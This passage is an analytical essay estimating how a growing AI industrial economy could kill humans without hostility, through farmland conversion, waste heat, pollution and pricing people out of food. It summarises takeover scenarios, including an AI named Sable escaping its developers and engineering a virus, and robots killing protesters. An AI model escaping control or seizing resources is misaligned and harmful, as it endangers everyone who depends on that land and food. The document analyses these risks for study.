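Specialists therefore suffer most. Mongabay cites research showing that human pressures have reduced local diversity by about 20% on average and replaced specialists with generalists. CREAF (2026), a Spanish ecological research centre, describes how widespread plants and animals on islands are making once-distinctive places more alike.

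Humans live on every continent except Antarctica, eat a great variety of foods, and use clothes, buildings and irrigation to live where they otherwise could not. Most of the land they have converted is now farmland that feeds them. The 44% in the table is the predicted share of species an area would lose if 90% of the land were lost, not the chance that humans would die out. The evidence for this relation comes from wild species, which cannot use technology such as greenhouses to make up for lost land.

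Generalist species survive only if their new surroundings contain something they can use. Rats thrive in cities because people store food and throw it away. An AI industrial economy would not need food, so its smelters and computing centres would have no scraps for rats, let alone enough food for people.

What does carry over to humans is the need for a minimum food-producing area. If each person needs an area *f* of productive land, then *N* people need at least

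*A*(min) = *N* × *f*

Farming takes up over a third of the world's land, or about 6,000 square metres per person, much of it pasture. People could live on far less. An adult who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day eats about 910,000 a year. A hectare of wheat with a typical yield of 3.5 tonnes provides nearly 12 million, so about 770 square metres would supply one person's energy. Doubling this to allow for seed, spoilage, poor harvests and other crops gives roughly 1,500 square metres.

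At that rate, feeding the world's population of just over eight billion would take about 12 million square kilometres, or 8% of all land. A community of 10,000 would need 15 square kilometres. Even if machines covered 99.99% of the world's land, the remaining 15,000 square kilometres could feed about ten million people if all of it were fertile and they had water, seed and fertiliser. These conditions are demanding, because the remaining land might be ice, desert or bare mountain.

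### Remnants and the last survivors

Converting most of a species' land to other uses can leave only a few survivors, but other causes often kill the last of them. The last known Pinta giant tortoise, from the Galápagos Islands, died in 2012 after about forty years in captivity. The species had been beyond recovery for decades because keepers never found the tortoise a mate of its own kind.

People have also brought species back from a few survivors. Díaz and colleagues credit conservation with saving at least 26 species of birds and six of hoofed mammals, including the Arabian oryx and Przewalski's horse. Breeders used captive animals to restore both after they had disappeared from the wild. Human survivors would not need another species to rescue them, because they could move between settlements, exchange seed and arrange marriages, provided the land between the settlements was still passable.

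Several surviving communities are much less likely to die out than one. Suppose ten separate communities each have an even chance of dying out within a century. If these risks are independent, the chance that all ten disappear is 1 in 1,024. That chance would be much higher if a drought or disease struck all of them at once, or if they kept losing land and so had less food in reserve.

Humans might also build up an extinction debt. A community could farm its last valley for decades with tools it could no longer replace, so its survival until then would not prove that it could last. To kill everyone directly by conversion, an AI industrial economy would have to take or ruin every patch of land large enough to support a lasting community, including steep, cloudy or remote land that would add little to its output.

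## Heat and toxic emissions from a growing AI economy

Almost all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, which can't be filtered out like soot or sulphur. The heat from present energy use warms the planet very little, and data centres contribute almost none of that warming. If energy use doubled about eight times, heat from nuclear and fuel-burning power stations could make large parts of the Earth too hot to live in. Toxic emissions are less likely to reach everyone, because most of them leave the air within days or weeks.

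### Why energy use ends as heat

A power station turns only part of its fuel's energy into electricity and releases the rest as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write the amount released as

*Q* = (1 − *η*)*E*

where *E* is the energy in the fuel and *η* is the station's efficiency. The efficiency cannot exceed 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot), with both temperatures in kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero. With steam at 800 kelvin and cooling water at 300, the ceiling is 62.5%, and real stations fall well short of it.

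Most of the electricity eventually turns into heat, as computer chips warm up and motors lose energy to friction. A little energy is stored in products such as aluminium, and a little escapes to space as light, but Balbi and Lingam treat the heat released as roughly equal to the energy used. Even if only a tenth became heat, any given level of warming would come just 3.3 doublings of energy use later.

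Coal, gas, uranium and fusion fuel would have kept their energy if nobody had used them, so all of it is extra heat. Sunlight arrives anyway, and a solar panel adds only what it absorbs beyond what the ground would have absorbed. Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat per watt of usable power as

(*A* − *A*(panel)) / (1 − *A*(panel))

where *A* is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3, and *A*(panel) is the share that the panel reflects. A perfectly black panel would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power.

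That is a minimum, because the formula assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into electricity. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light, turns 20% into electricity, and sits on desert sand that reflects 30%. For every 100 watts of sunlight, it supplies 20 watts of electricity and absorbs 20 watts more than the sand would, so it adds one watt of heat per watt of electricity. A typical fuel-burning power station adds about three. On dark ground, a panel adds almost no extra heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe, which is a fair approximation except where panels cover bright deserts.

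### From terawatts to degrees

Energy use now adds about 20 terawatts of heat to the Earth's surface and air. Averaged over the planet's 510 trillion square metres, this heat forcing is about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with about 240 watts per square metre of absorbed sunlight. Balbi and Lingam cite a forcing of 2.7 watts per square metre for the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air, nearly seventy times the heat forcing from energy use.

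Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of just under 4 watts per square metre. An economy would have to use about 2,000 terawatts to match that with heat alone, which is 100 times present use, or 6.6 doublings. A forcing of 12 watts per square metre would take about 6,000 terawatts, or a little over eight doublings of present use.

Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the surface by about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. That is roughly 0.75 °C for each watt per square metre. If waste heat has the same effect, 12 watts per square metre would warm the planet by about 9 °C, or between 7.5 and 12 °C across the likely range.

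This straight-line estimate is reasonable for the first few degrees. Further warming changes clouds, melts the remaining ice and adds water vapour, a greenhouse gas, to the air, so the estimate is little more than a guess beyond about 10 °C. It fails completely at high enough temperatures, because a hot, wet atmosphere can send only a limited amount of heat to space, probably about 280 to 300 watts per square metre. If sunlight and waste heat together exceeded that limit, the surface would keep warming until the oceans had evaporated. On these figures, the danger begins at 40 to 60 watts per square metre of waste heat, about ten doublings from now, although clouds and dry regions could raise the limit.

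If a growing AI economy kept burning fossil fuels, greenhouse warming would become a problem before waste heat did. People now emit about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, and roughly half of it stays in the air. If those emissions doubled every year, carbon dioxide in the air would reach twice its pre-industrial level in a little over five years. Waste heat matters most for an economy that has switched to nuclear power, which emits very little carbon dioxide.

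### How much heat people can survive

People cool themselves by sweating, which works poorly in humid air. Researchers therefore measure heat stress by wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, sweat can no longer cool the skin enough, and even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours. Sherwood and Huber proposed in 2010 that 12 °C of global warming would bring such conditions to large parts of the Earth.

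Later experiments suggest that heat becomes dangerous at lower temperatures. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University had young, healthy volunteers do light activity in a heated chamber. The volunteers' body temperature began to climb steadily at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C in humid air, and between 25 and 28 °C in hot, dry air. Above these limits the body can no longer keep its temperature stable, though death would take longer. The limits are lower for older people.

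If the limit in humid regions is 4 °C lower than Sherwood and Huber assumed, about 8 °C of warming might have the effects they expected from 12 °C. A growing economy would reach 8 °C a little over half a doubling time before it reached 12 °C. Neither figure is an estimate of the warming that would kill everyone, because mountains and polar regions would stay cooler and people with electricity could cool their buildings.

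### Balbi and Lingam's model

Balbi and Lingam, who study life on other planets, wanted to know how long any Earth-like planet could stay habitable if its inhabitants used ever more energy. They assume that energy use grows by a fixed percentage each year, that all of it becomes heat, and that the planet goes on reflecting the same share of sunlight. The planet then warms until it radiates as much heat as it receives. If *T* is the starting temperature in kelvin, *Q* the waste heat per square metre and *F* the sunlight absorbed per square metre, the warming is

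Δ*T* = *T* × [(1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4) − 1]

As a check, they applied the formula to a forecast of 1.2 watts per square metre for the continental United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

Balbi and Lingam chose two levels of warming as thresholds. The lower is 6 °C, because models of food webs suggest that a rapid rise of that size could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. Earlier work had used Sherwood and Huber's 12 °C, but Balbi and Lingam thought it might be too high because it doesn't account for how species depend on one another. The upper threshold is 42 °C, which would bring the average surface temperature to about 57 °C. At that temperature, water vapour rises high into the atmosphere, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space, so the planet gradually loses its oceans.

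The table applies the formula to today's 20 terawatts. Besides the two thresholds, it includes Sherwood and Huber's 12 °C and, in the last row, the point at which the average surface temperature reaches 100 °C.

| Warming | Heat forcing (W/m²) | Energy use (TW) | Doublings from today | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 20 | 10,400 | 9.0 | 630 | 320 |
| 12 °C | 42 | 21,500 | 10.1 | 700 | 350 |
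| 42 °C | 172 | 88,000 | 12.1 | 840 | 420 |
| 85 °C | 432 | 220,000 | 13.4 | 940 | 470 |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet growing at 1% a year would lose habitable conditions within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, which on Earth was around 1800. Faster growth shortens the time in proportion, so 2% growth halves it. An economy that doubled every year would pass the levels in all four rows of the table within 14 years, if the climate responded as quickly as the economy grew.

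The formula probably underestimates warming. It gives only 1.2 °C for a forcing equal to doubled carbon dioxide, because it leaves out the extra water vapour and melting ice that raise the usual estimate to 3 °C. Balbi and Lingam also call their warming figures underestimates. If each additional watt per square metre caused 0.75 °C of warming, the planet would warm by 12 °C after 8.7 doublings instead of 10.1.

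The assumption of steady growth is more doubtful, because heat might slow the economy that produces it. *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) models an economy in which higher temperatures reduce both output and productivity growth. This economy stagnates but does not collapse. In the long run, its output can grow only as fast as heat-saving technology improves, and growth eventually stops if that technology never improves.

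Curtis and Lugauer's dates look much too early. In their baseline case, waste heat warms the planet by 1 to 2 °C by 2100. But if energy use grew by 1.5% a year, heat forcing in 2100 would be about 0.12 watts per square metre, enough for about a tenth of a degree. Their result about stagnation could still hold at a later date. It depends on heat damaging production, and they took their damage formula from research on the present economy, which relies on human workers and farms. An AI industrial economy would lose far less output at temperatures that killed people, so heat would slow its growth too late to save anyone.

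### The boiling-oceans scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe death by waste heat in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the story, as summarised in I'd Rather Be Writing's review of the book, an AI called Sable escapes its developers and engineers a virus that causes cancer, which leaves people dependent on treatments that AI designs. It later develops tiny molecular machines and fusion reactors. Fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for humans but not for factories, and the oceans boil away.

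The virus is a deliberate attack, but the final heating is poisoning by waste, because Sable gains nothing from the resulting deaths. Soares describes the general idea in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He argues that an AI that does not care about people would get more of what it wants by collecting more sunlight and running more computers, and that people would die "just like ants dying under skyscrapers".

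A shortage of fuel would not prevent this. Deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fusion reactors would use, makes up a tiny share of seawater, but Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that the oceans hold enough to supply 15.8 trillion exajoules. At 220,000 terawatts, the level in the last row of the table, that would last more than two million years.

Boiling the oceans would take far more heat than killing people would. Heating all the seawater to boiling point and evaporating it takes roughly 3.6 billion exajoules. An economy using 220,000 terawatts would need about 500 years to produce that much heat, even if all of it went into the water. Doing it in ten years would require energy use to double about 19 times from today's level. Heat stress would threaten most people about ten doublings earlier, so the scenario does not depend on the oceans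 boiling.

The heat would also impair machines, but less than it would harm people. If a reactor runs at 900 kelvin and the surroundings warm from 15 to 100 °C, its maximum efficiency falls from 68% to 59%. Ordinary computer chips would need refrigeration well before that point, which uses energy and produces still more heat. An AI might therefore limit the warming for its own sake, but a temperature that suits machines could be far too hot for people. The AI could also use solar power or build in space. The scenario is physically possible, and its likelihood depends on whether anyone builds such a system and what goals it would have.

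### The 2026 papers on AI's heat

Nachtrieb and Smith define the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 °C. They estimate that an economy growing at 1% a year would reach it in about 1,000 years. At 15%, the recent growth rate of electricity use by data centres, it would take 67 years. Nachtrieb works at MIT's business school and Smith at Blue Origin, a rocket company. They call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step".

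The 67-year estimate applies the data centres' growth rate to the whole world's energy use, including cars and steelworks. If only data centres grew by 15% a year, they would take nearly 40 years to match the world's present energy use, so the limit would be more than a century away. A smaller error in the other direction is that the equations start the Earth at −18 °C, the temperature it would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real average of 15 °C halves the energy needed and brings the date forward by about five years.

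A blog post, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), calls the 67 years an upper bound because the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 100 °C. The post is right about habitability, but 67 years is an upper bound only if all energy use grows by 15% a year. The post also points out that building more data centres every year takes energy, in addition to the energy used to run them.

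A much shorter countdown comes from Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. They write that the Earth will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. The calculation has two steps. They take the planet to be 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, and multiply this by the energy needed to warm it by one degree:

0.3 °C × 4.76 × 10²³ joules per °C ≈ 1.42 × 10²³ joules

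They then divide by the heat the Earth gains each year, 2.19 × 10²² joules, which gives 6.5 years. The Earth gains heat because it absorbs more energy from sunlight than it radiates, and this energy imbalance averages 1.36 watts per square metre.

AI's heat accounts for very little of this imbalance. Data centres use about 55 gigawatts, or 0.0001 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is less than one ten-thousandth of the imbalance. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that greenhouse gases are the main cause and call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". The 6.5 years is therefore an estimate of how long ordinary climate change will take to pass 1.5 °C, which governments adopted as a goal in 2015. Passing 1.5 °C raises many risks, including the loss of coral reefs and ice sheets, but there is no good evidence that it would trigger the "irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem" that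 Zhu and Zhu describe.

They also suggest that uncontrolled AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. By their method, shortening it to five would take an average of about 200 terawatts of extra heat over those years. That is ten times the world's present energy use and more than 3,000 times that of all data centres. Even if data centres' energy use doubled every year, it would still be far below 200 terawatts after five years.

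Their figure for the energy needed to warm the planet can also be used to estimate how long the upper ocean, which absorbs most of that energy, would delay the warming. The delay in reaching any given temperature is about 20 years if energy use grows by 1.3% a year, but only about four years if energy use doubles every year, although the economy grows sixteenfold in that time. The delay would be shorter on land, where people live, because land warms faster than the sea.

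An economy that keeps doubling would soon use up any savings from efficiency. Halving the energy needed for everything postpones each heat limit by one doubling. Zhu and Zhu also argue that AI could cool the planet by cutting waste elsewhere, for example by finding routes that save fuel for the more than 40,000 large ships at sea, but they accept that savings make production cheaper and encourage more of it.

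### Heat around data centres

In a 2026 preprint, *The data heat island effect*, Andrea Marinoni and colleagues reported much larger effects close to data centres. In satellite measurements from 2004 to 2024, they found that the land surface warmed by 2 °C on average after a data centre began operating, and by up to 9 °C in extreme cases. They also found warming of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away, and counted more than 340 million people living within 10 kilometres of a data centre as affected.

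The blogger Andy Masley argues that the satellites mostly detected new roofs and car parks. The satellites measured the temperature of the ground or whatever covered it, which can differ greatly from air temperature. In sunshine, roofs and tarmac are often 20 °C or more hotter than grass. Each satellite pixel covered about a quarter of a square kilometre, so paving a tenth of a grassy pixel would raise its average by 2 °C without warming the remaining grass. The study had no comparison group of warehouses or other large buildings, so it could not show whether data centres warmed the surface more than those buildings would.

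Masley also estimates how much the waste heat could warm the ground. A large data centre using 100 megawatts would supply 12.5 watts per square metre if its heat were spread over a circle 1.6 kilometres in radius. Outdoor surfaces lose at least 10 to 15 watts per square metre for each degree they warm, so even if all the heat reached the ground, it could not quite produce the 1.5 °C of warming that the study found at that distance. Most of the heat rises or blows away, and Masley supposes that 2 to 5% reaches the ground, which would explain only 1 to 3% of the warming.

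That share is his own guess, but the missing comparison group is a serious flaw whatever the true share is. He admits that he cannot explain why the temperature jumped when the data centres began operating, although builders would have covered the ground months earlier. He suggests that the recorded opening dates may be unreliable. He cites a later study that measured air temperatures downwind of data centres and found slight warming nearby that soon faded.

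The 12.5 watts per square metre in Masley's example is about the same as the forcing that would warm the whole planet by 9 °C. Around a single data centre, that much heat causes little warming because the wind carries it to cooler places. If every square metre of the Earth released that much heat, there would be no cooler places, and the planet could lose the heat only by radiating it to space. For each degree of warming, the planet radiates only about 1.3 more watts per square metre, while a patch of ground can pass 10 to 15 more to the air. Local measurements around data centres are therefore a poor guide to the effects of global heating.

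### Toxic emissions that could spread worldwide

A pollutant could poison people everywhere only if it stayed in the air or water long enough to spread around the world and was still toxic once diluted that much. Air from one hemisphere takes about a year to mix with air from the other. Rain and chemical reactions remove sulphur dioxide and soot within days, so these pollutants do most of their harm within a few hundred or a few thousand kilometres of the source.

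Sulphur dioxide builds up very little because it leaves the air after about two days. Industry emits about 80 million tonnes a year, but less than half a million tonnes is in the air at any time. Spread evenly, that is about 0.04 parts per billion. The gas is immediately dangerous at 100 parts per million, which is more than two million times as much. Emissions would have to double about 21 times for the world average to reach that level, though people near smelters could die much sooner. An economy powered by fuel or nuclear energy would overheat the planet long before the world average became that dangerous.

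A few toxic substances travel worldwide. Mercury vapour stays in the air for months. Once the mercury reaches water, microbes turn some of it into a more poisonous form that builds up in fish. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which manufacturers once used in electrical equipment, evaporate in warm places and condense in cold ones, so they reach Arctic animals that live far from any factory. Some fluorinated chemicals break down so slowly that they now turn up in rain almost everywhere. These substances damage health, but their present levels are far below what would kill whole populations.

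Mercury is closer to a harmful level than most pollutants. Clean air contains about 1.5 billionths of a gram per cubic metre, and American regulators consider 300 billionths safe to breathe for a lifetime. The concentration would have to double between seven and eight times to reach that limit. Mercury in fish would cause harm earlier, mainly to people who eat a lot of fish. But workers developed tremors only at around 25,000 billionths of a gram per cubic metre, which is 14 doublings above the level in clean air, and an economy that stopped burning coal would release less mercury for each unit of energy.

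The atmosphere's size offers some protection against other poisons, because one part per million of its weight is about five billion tonnes, more than twice the world's yearly steel production. Some chemicals kill at much lower concentrations, but industry does not release them in bulk. Carbon dioxide is the main waste that people release on this scale. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of resources would raise its concentration to roughly 8,000 parts per million if all the carbon dioxide stayed in the air. That exceeds the usual workplace limit of 5,000 but is well below the 40,000 at which breathing it becomes immediately dangerous, and the warming would do far more damage than breathing the gas.

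Heavy industry also emits persistent gases that warm the planet but are harmless to breathe, so regulators who tested only for toxicity would miss the danger. Aluminium smelters and chip factories emit carbon tetrafluoride, which traps thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. It can last 50,000 years in the air, so almost all the carbon tetrafluoride the economy had ever emitted would still be there.

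Machines would tolerate most of these pollutants because they have no lungs, nerves or developing embryos to damage. Carbon monoxide, for example, kills people by binding to hemoglobin in their blood, so it would not harm robots in this way. But acid gases corrode metal and circuit boards, and dust ruins chips during manufacture. An AI economy would have reason to protect its equipment from them, but it could do so by filtering the air that enters its buildings, which would leave the air outside as dirty as before.

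### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the clearest case of an industrial waste that spread through the whole atmosphere and threatened people everywhere. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as safe refrigerants because they were not flammable or poisonous. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last for decades and eventually drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light.

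In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that ultraviolet light would break up CFCs there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged from the reactions that destroy ozone, so one atom may destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules. Toxicity tests on CFCs could not have revealed this danger, because the harm came from losing the ozone.

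In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which at first cut CFC production and later ended nearly all of it. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had opposed early restrictions but came to support international limits. Chemists could develop substitutes, which helped. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because natural processes take a long time to remove CFCs from the atmosphere, and scientists expect the Antarctic hole to close in the 2060s.

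A team led by NASA scientists simulated what would have happened without the agreement if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. They found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have gone by 2065. People in cities such as Washington would have been sunburned after about five minutes in the summer sun, and crops and marine life would also have been harmed. The team did not estimate whether humans could have survived.

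The people who made CFCs, their customers and voters all needed the ozone layer's protection, so they had reasons to stop the emissions, and they had the power to do it. An AI industrial economy would have much weaker reasons. Ultraviolet light makes plastics and cable insulation brittle, but machines could replace or coat those parts. If people still controlled the factories, they could restrict the emissions, as they did in 1987, provided they had enough time. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and an emission that doubled every year would have grown about 8,000-fold in that time.

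## Farmland, electricity, water and oxygen as things an AI economy would take

If an AI economy ran on solar power, its panels could cover all the world's cropland once energy use had doubled three to four times from today's level. People could starve before then if machines outbid them for the land. Depriving people of drinking water or oxygen would be much harder, because drinking water takes little energy to make and the air holds far more oxygen than burning all the world's fuel could use up.

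### Critch and Tsimerman's scenario

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the ways AI might kill all or almost all humans by whether anyone intends the killing. Their example of an unintended case is a story in which solar panels replace farmland.

In the story, language models take over business correspondence and humanoid robots become common. Some countries grant robots legal rights and later let AI systems stand for election. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon make and buy most goods, and people become a minority of customers and voters. In one region after another, using land for solar panels and other infrastructure then becomes more profitable than growing crops. Food runs short, and in some places pollution reaches levels toxic to people but harmless to machines. Some people protest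 violently, and machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years of the world giving up farming, most of the remaining people die, mainly of hunger.

The panels count as conversion of space, because moving them to a desert would save the crops. The toxic pollution counts as poisoning by waste. Depletion is harder to identify, since robots do not eat. But Critch and Tsimerman write that fewer and fewer people can compete for a meal, which suggests that food still exists and most people cannot afford it. This is called pricing out, and it counts as depletion here because depletion is judged by how much of an input the victims can get.

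Killing the protesters is deliberate, so it doesn't count as non-hostile extinction. Critch and Tsimerman still class the whole story as unintentional, because most people die of hunger. That is debatable, since the protesters might have saved the farms if they had won. The story also doesn't describe extinction, because it ends with most of the remaining people dead and leaves out what happens to the others.

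### How much power cropland would yield

The world had about 1,600 million hectares of cropland in 2023, or 16 million square kilometres, according to FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025), from the UN's food and agriculture agency. The power density of a solar farm is the average power it supplies per square metre of land, counting nights, clouds and the gaps between panels. At 10 to 15 watts per square metre, the world's cropland would supply

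16 × 10¹² m² × 10 to 15 W/m² = 160 to 240 TW

That is 8 to 12 times present energy use, or 3 to 3.6 doublings.

Existing solar farms mostly fall at or below the bottom of that range. Leger, Matassa and colleagues collected data on 628 large solar farms for *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (2021). A good panel turns about 20% of sunlight into electricity, but most of these farms converted only about 5% of the sunlight falling on the whole site. The paper's fitted curve implies about 7 watts per square metre in cloudy places and 10 in very sunny ones.

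American data are more favourable. DP Tribune quotes a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found yearly yields of 1.10 gigawatt-hours per hectare for fixed panels and 0.97 for panels that follow the sun, which work out at 12.5 and 11 watts per square metre. Bolinger's *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* reports that yields per unit of land rose by 25 to 33% between 2011 and 2019. Another such rise would bring fixed panels to about 16 watts per square metre. At 7 watts per square metre, cropland would supply only 112 terawatts, so the choice of figure changes the limit by about one doubling.

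Electricity also does more work than the same amount of energy from fuel. The think tank Ember estimates, in the Energy Institute's review, that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. An all-electric economy might therefore do today's work with about 7 terawatts. An economy that covered all cropland would be 4.6 to 5.2 doublings larger than today's, measured by the work it could do.

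Food would run short well before solar panels covered all cropland. At about 1,500 square metres per person, feeding everyone takes some 12 million square kilometres, which leaves about 4 million to spare. Panels on that spare land would supply 40 to 60 terawatts, two to three times present energy use, but people would have to give up most of the meat, biofuel and cotton that cropland now supports, or plough up pasture.

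#### Why panels might pay better than crops

Crops capture very little of the sunlight that reaches them. The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person, and a diet of 2,500 kilocalories a day supplies about 120 watts, so each square metre yields about 0.06 watts of eaten food. Solar panels yield roughly 200 times as much. Much of the gap exists because some cropland grows animal feed, fuel and fibre, and because people waste food. Maize yields about 0.35 watts of edible energy per square metre, based on figures from Leger and colleagues, but that is still about a thirtieth of what panels yield.

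A kilowatt-hour of food energy in wheat sells for around six cents, which is in the same range as electricity, so land that produces more energy also earns more. FAO puts the value of farm output at almost $900 a hectare a year, or about $2,700 if all of it came from cropland, which is a third of farmland. A hectare of solar panels produces about a million kilowatt-hours a year, worth $30,000 at three cents each.

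Most of that income now goes to pay for the panels. A hectare holds 0.6 to 0.9 megawatts of panels, which cost $600,000 to $900,000 at roughly a dollar a watt. Spread over 30 years, that is $20,000 to $30,000 a year before interest. Solar power therefore earns only modest profits today, and builders run out of customers or grid connections long before they run out of land. In an economy where robots made the panels cheaply and could use any amount of power, Critch and Tsimerman's claim that panels pay better would hold almost everywhere.

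### Deserts, oceans and nuclear plants

Machines could use other land before farmland. FAO counts 41.5 million square kilometres of land that is neither farmed nor forested, including deserts, glaciers and cities. The table assumes that half of this land is suitable for solar panels, that all panels yield 10 watts per square metre, and that the machines use cropland last.

| Land, in order of use | Area (million km²) | Total power so far (TW) | Doublings from today |
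|---|---|---|---|
| Half of deserts and other land | 20.8 | 208 | 3.4 |
| Pasture | 32.0 | 528 | 4.7 |
| Forest | 40.5 | 933 | 5.5 |
| Cropland | 16.0 | 1,093 | 5.8 |

Under this arrangement, the panels would cover all the world's pasture after 4.7 doublings and start to cover cropland after 5.5. If the economy doubled every year, they would then cover all the cropland in less than three months.

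The extra sunlight in deserts helps solar farms less than one might expect. Leger and colleagues found that solar farms in sunnier places convert a smaller share of the light into power, possibly because heat makes panels less efficient. By their figures, a site with 2.5 times as much sunlight supplies only about 1.4 times as much power. Builders may be attracted more by the low land prices and by how few people live there to object.

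The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres, enough for solar panels to produce 3,600 terawatts at the same power density, or 7.5 doublings. Engineers have floated panels mainly on lakes and reservoirs, and waves, salt and storms would make this much harder on the open sea. Panels there would spare farmland but shade the plankton that fish depend on.

Nuclear plants need far less room, although estimates depend on what they count. *Energy Sprawl Is the Largest Driver of Land Use Change* gives a direct footprint of 0.13 square kilometres for each terawatt-hour generated per year, or nearly 900 watts per square metre. *Spatial energy density of large-scale electricity generation from power sources worldwide* implies about 215 watts per square metre for plants at the low end of the usual range. *Energy Sprawl or Energy Efficiency*, which counts all the land affected, implies only 40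 to 60. Generating 200 terawatts of electricity would take an area slightly smaller than the United Kingdom by the most favourable estimate, and about five million square kilometres, equal to nearly a third of all cropland, by the least favourable.

Fuel would be a tighter limit than land for ordinary reactors. The world's reactors supply about 0.3 terawatts of electricity and use nearly 70,000 tonnes of uranium a year. At 200 terawatts, they would use up the roughly eight million tonnes of known resources in about ten weeks. Breeder reactors, which turn the unused part of the uranium into fuel, might get sixty times as much energy from the same uranium, so it would last more than ten years. Fusion would remove the fuel limit. Supplying 200 terawatts from breeder or fusion plants would also release about 600 terawatts of heat, enough to warm the planet by roughly 1 °C.

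### Pricing out

People can starve even when farmers could grow enough food for them. Solar panels on 1,500 square metres, enough land to feed one person, would supply an average of 18 kilowatts, or about 158,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If a solar company could make one cent per kilowatt-hour after all costs except rent, it could offer the landowner about $1,600 a year. Anyone who wanted food from that plot would have to pay at least that much for the land alone. Roughly 800 million people live below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year.

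Today, competition between builders would soon eliminate a profit of one cent. The profit could last only if suitable land became scarce, and landowners would then collect most of it as rent. Clearing more land would lower rents only until machines had filled the new land too, much as plants that can survive on little carbon dioxide use up any extra under Tilman's *R\** rule.

People can starve when other buyers drive up the price of food, as happened in Bengal in 1943. Wartime spending in Calcutta raised the price of rice faster than rural labourers' wages, and two to three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Other historians think the harvest was worse than he estimated, but even if it was, the poor went hungry first because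 they could not afford food.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how something similar could happen to most people. About 60% of American national income now goes to workers, who spend much of it on goods for themselves. If AI did the work, most of that income would go elsewhere. AI systems might then outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grew. Firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because they could earn more by supplying AI systems. People might be unable to afford food even if AI made entertainment and medical advice almost free.

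The strength of this argument depends on who owns the land. People own nearly all of it now, and a farmer whose fields became a hundred times more valuable could rent out most of them and live on the rest. Shareholders and people with a guaranteed income could also outbid some machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich in absolute terms while losing influence over the economy.

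Owners could still lose their land, however. A heavily indebted farmer may have to sell, and a property tax based on what the land would earn with solar panels could force out someone who grows only food. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states that no longer needed their citizens to pay taxes on wages or serve as soldiers would have less reason to protect them. Pricing out would kill everyone only if it reached even subsistence farmers, who buy very little. High food prices would not starve those who kept fertile land.

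### Food from electricity

People could also eat food that microbes make with electricity, and Leger and colleagues calculated how much this could produce. Solar panels power equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and other machines capture carbon dioxide from the air. Bacteria in a tank grow on these gases. If the product is for people, the factory then removes the nucleic acids, which can cause gout in large amounts, and keeps the protein.

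For the hydrogen route, the share of sunlight that ends up as food is roughly

0.05 × 0.70 × 0.32 × 0.55 × 0.67 ≈ 0.004

The share of sunlight that becomes food depends on the efficiency of the solar farm, of splitting water, of bacterial growth and of extracting the protein, and on the share of electricity left after running everything else. Only 0.4% of the sunlight becomes food, but crops convert less. In a sunny place, one hectare of panels could supply 15 tonnes of protein a year, enough for more than 500 people, while a hectare of soybeans would supply enough for 40.

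A hectare could not fully feed 500 people, because protein provides only about an eighth of their calories. The process turns about 8% of the solar farm's electricity into food energy, so supplying all 120 watts a person needs at that efficiency would take about 1.5 kilowatts of electricity. Solar panels could supply that from about 150 square metres of land, a tenth of the farmland needed to feed the same person. Feeding everyone alive this way would take about 12 terawatts, or 60% of the world's present energy use. People cannot live on protein alone, but some bacteria make large amounts of the fats found in palm oil.

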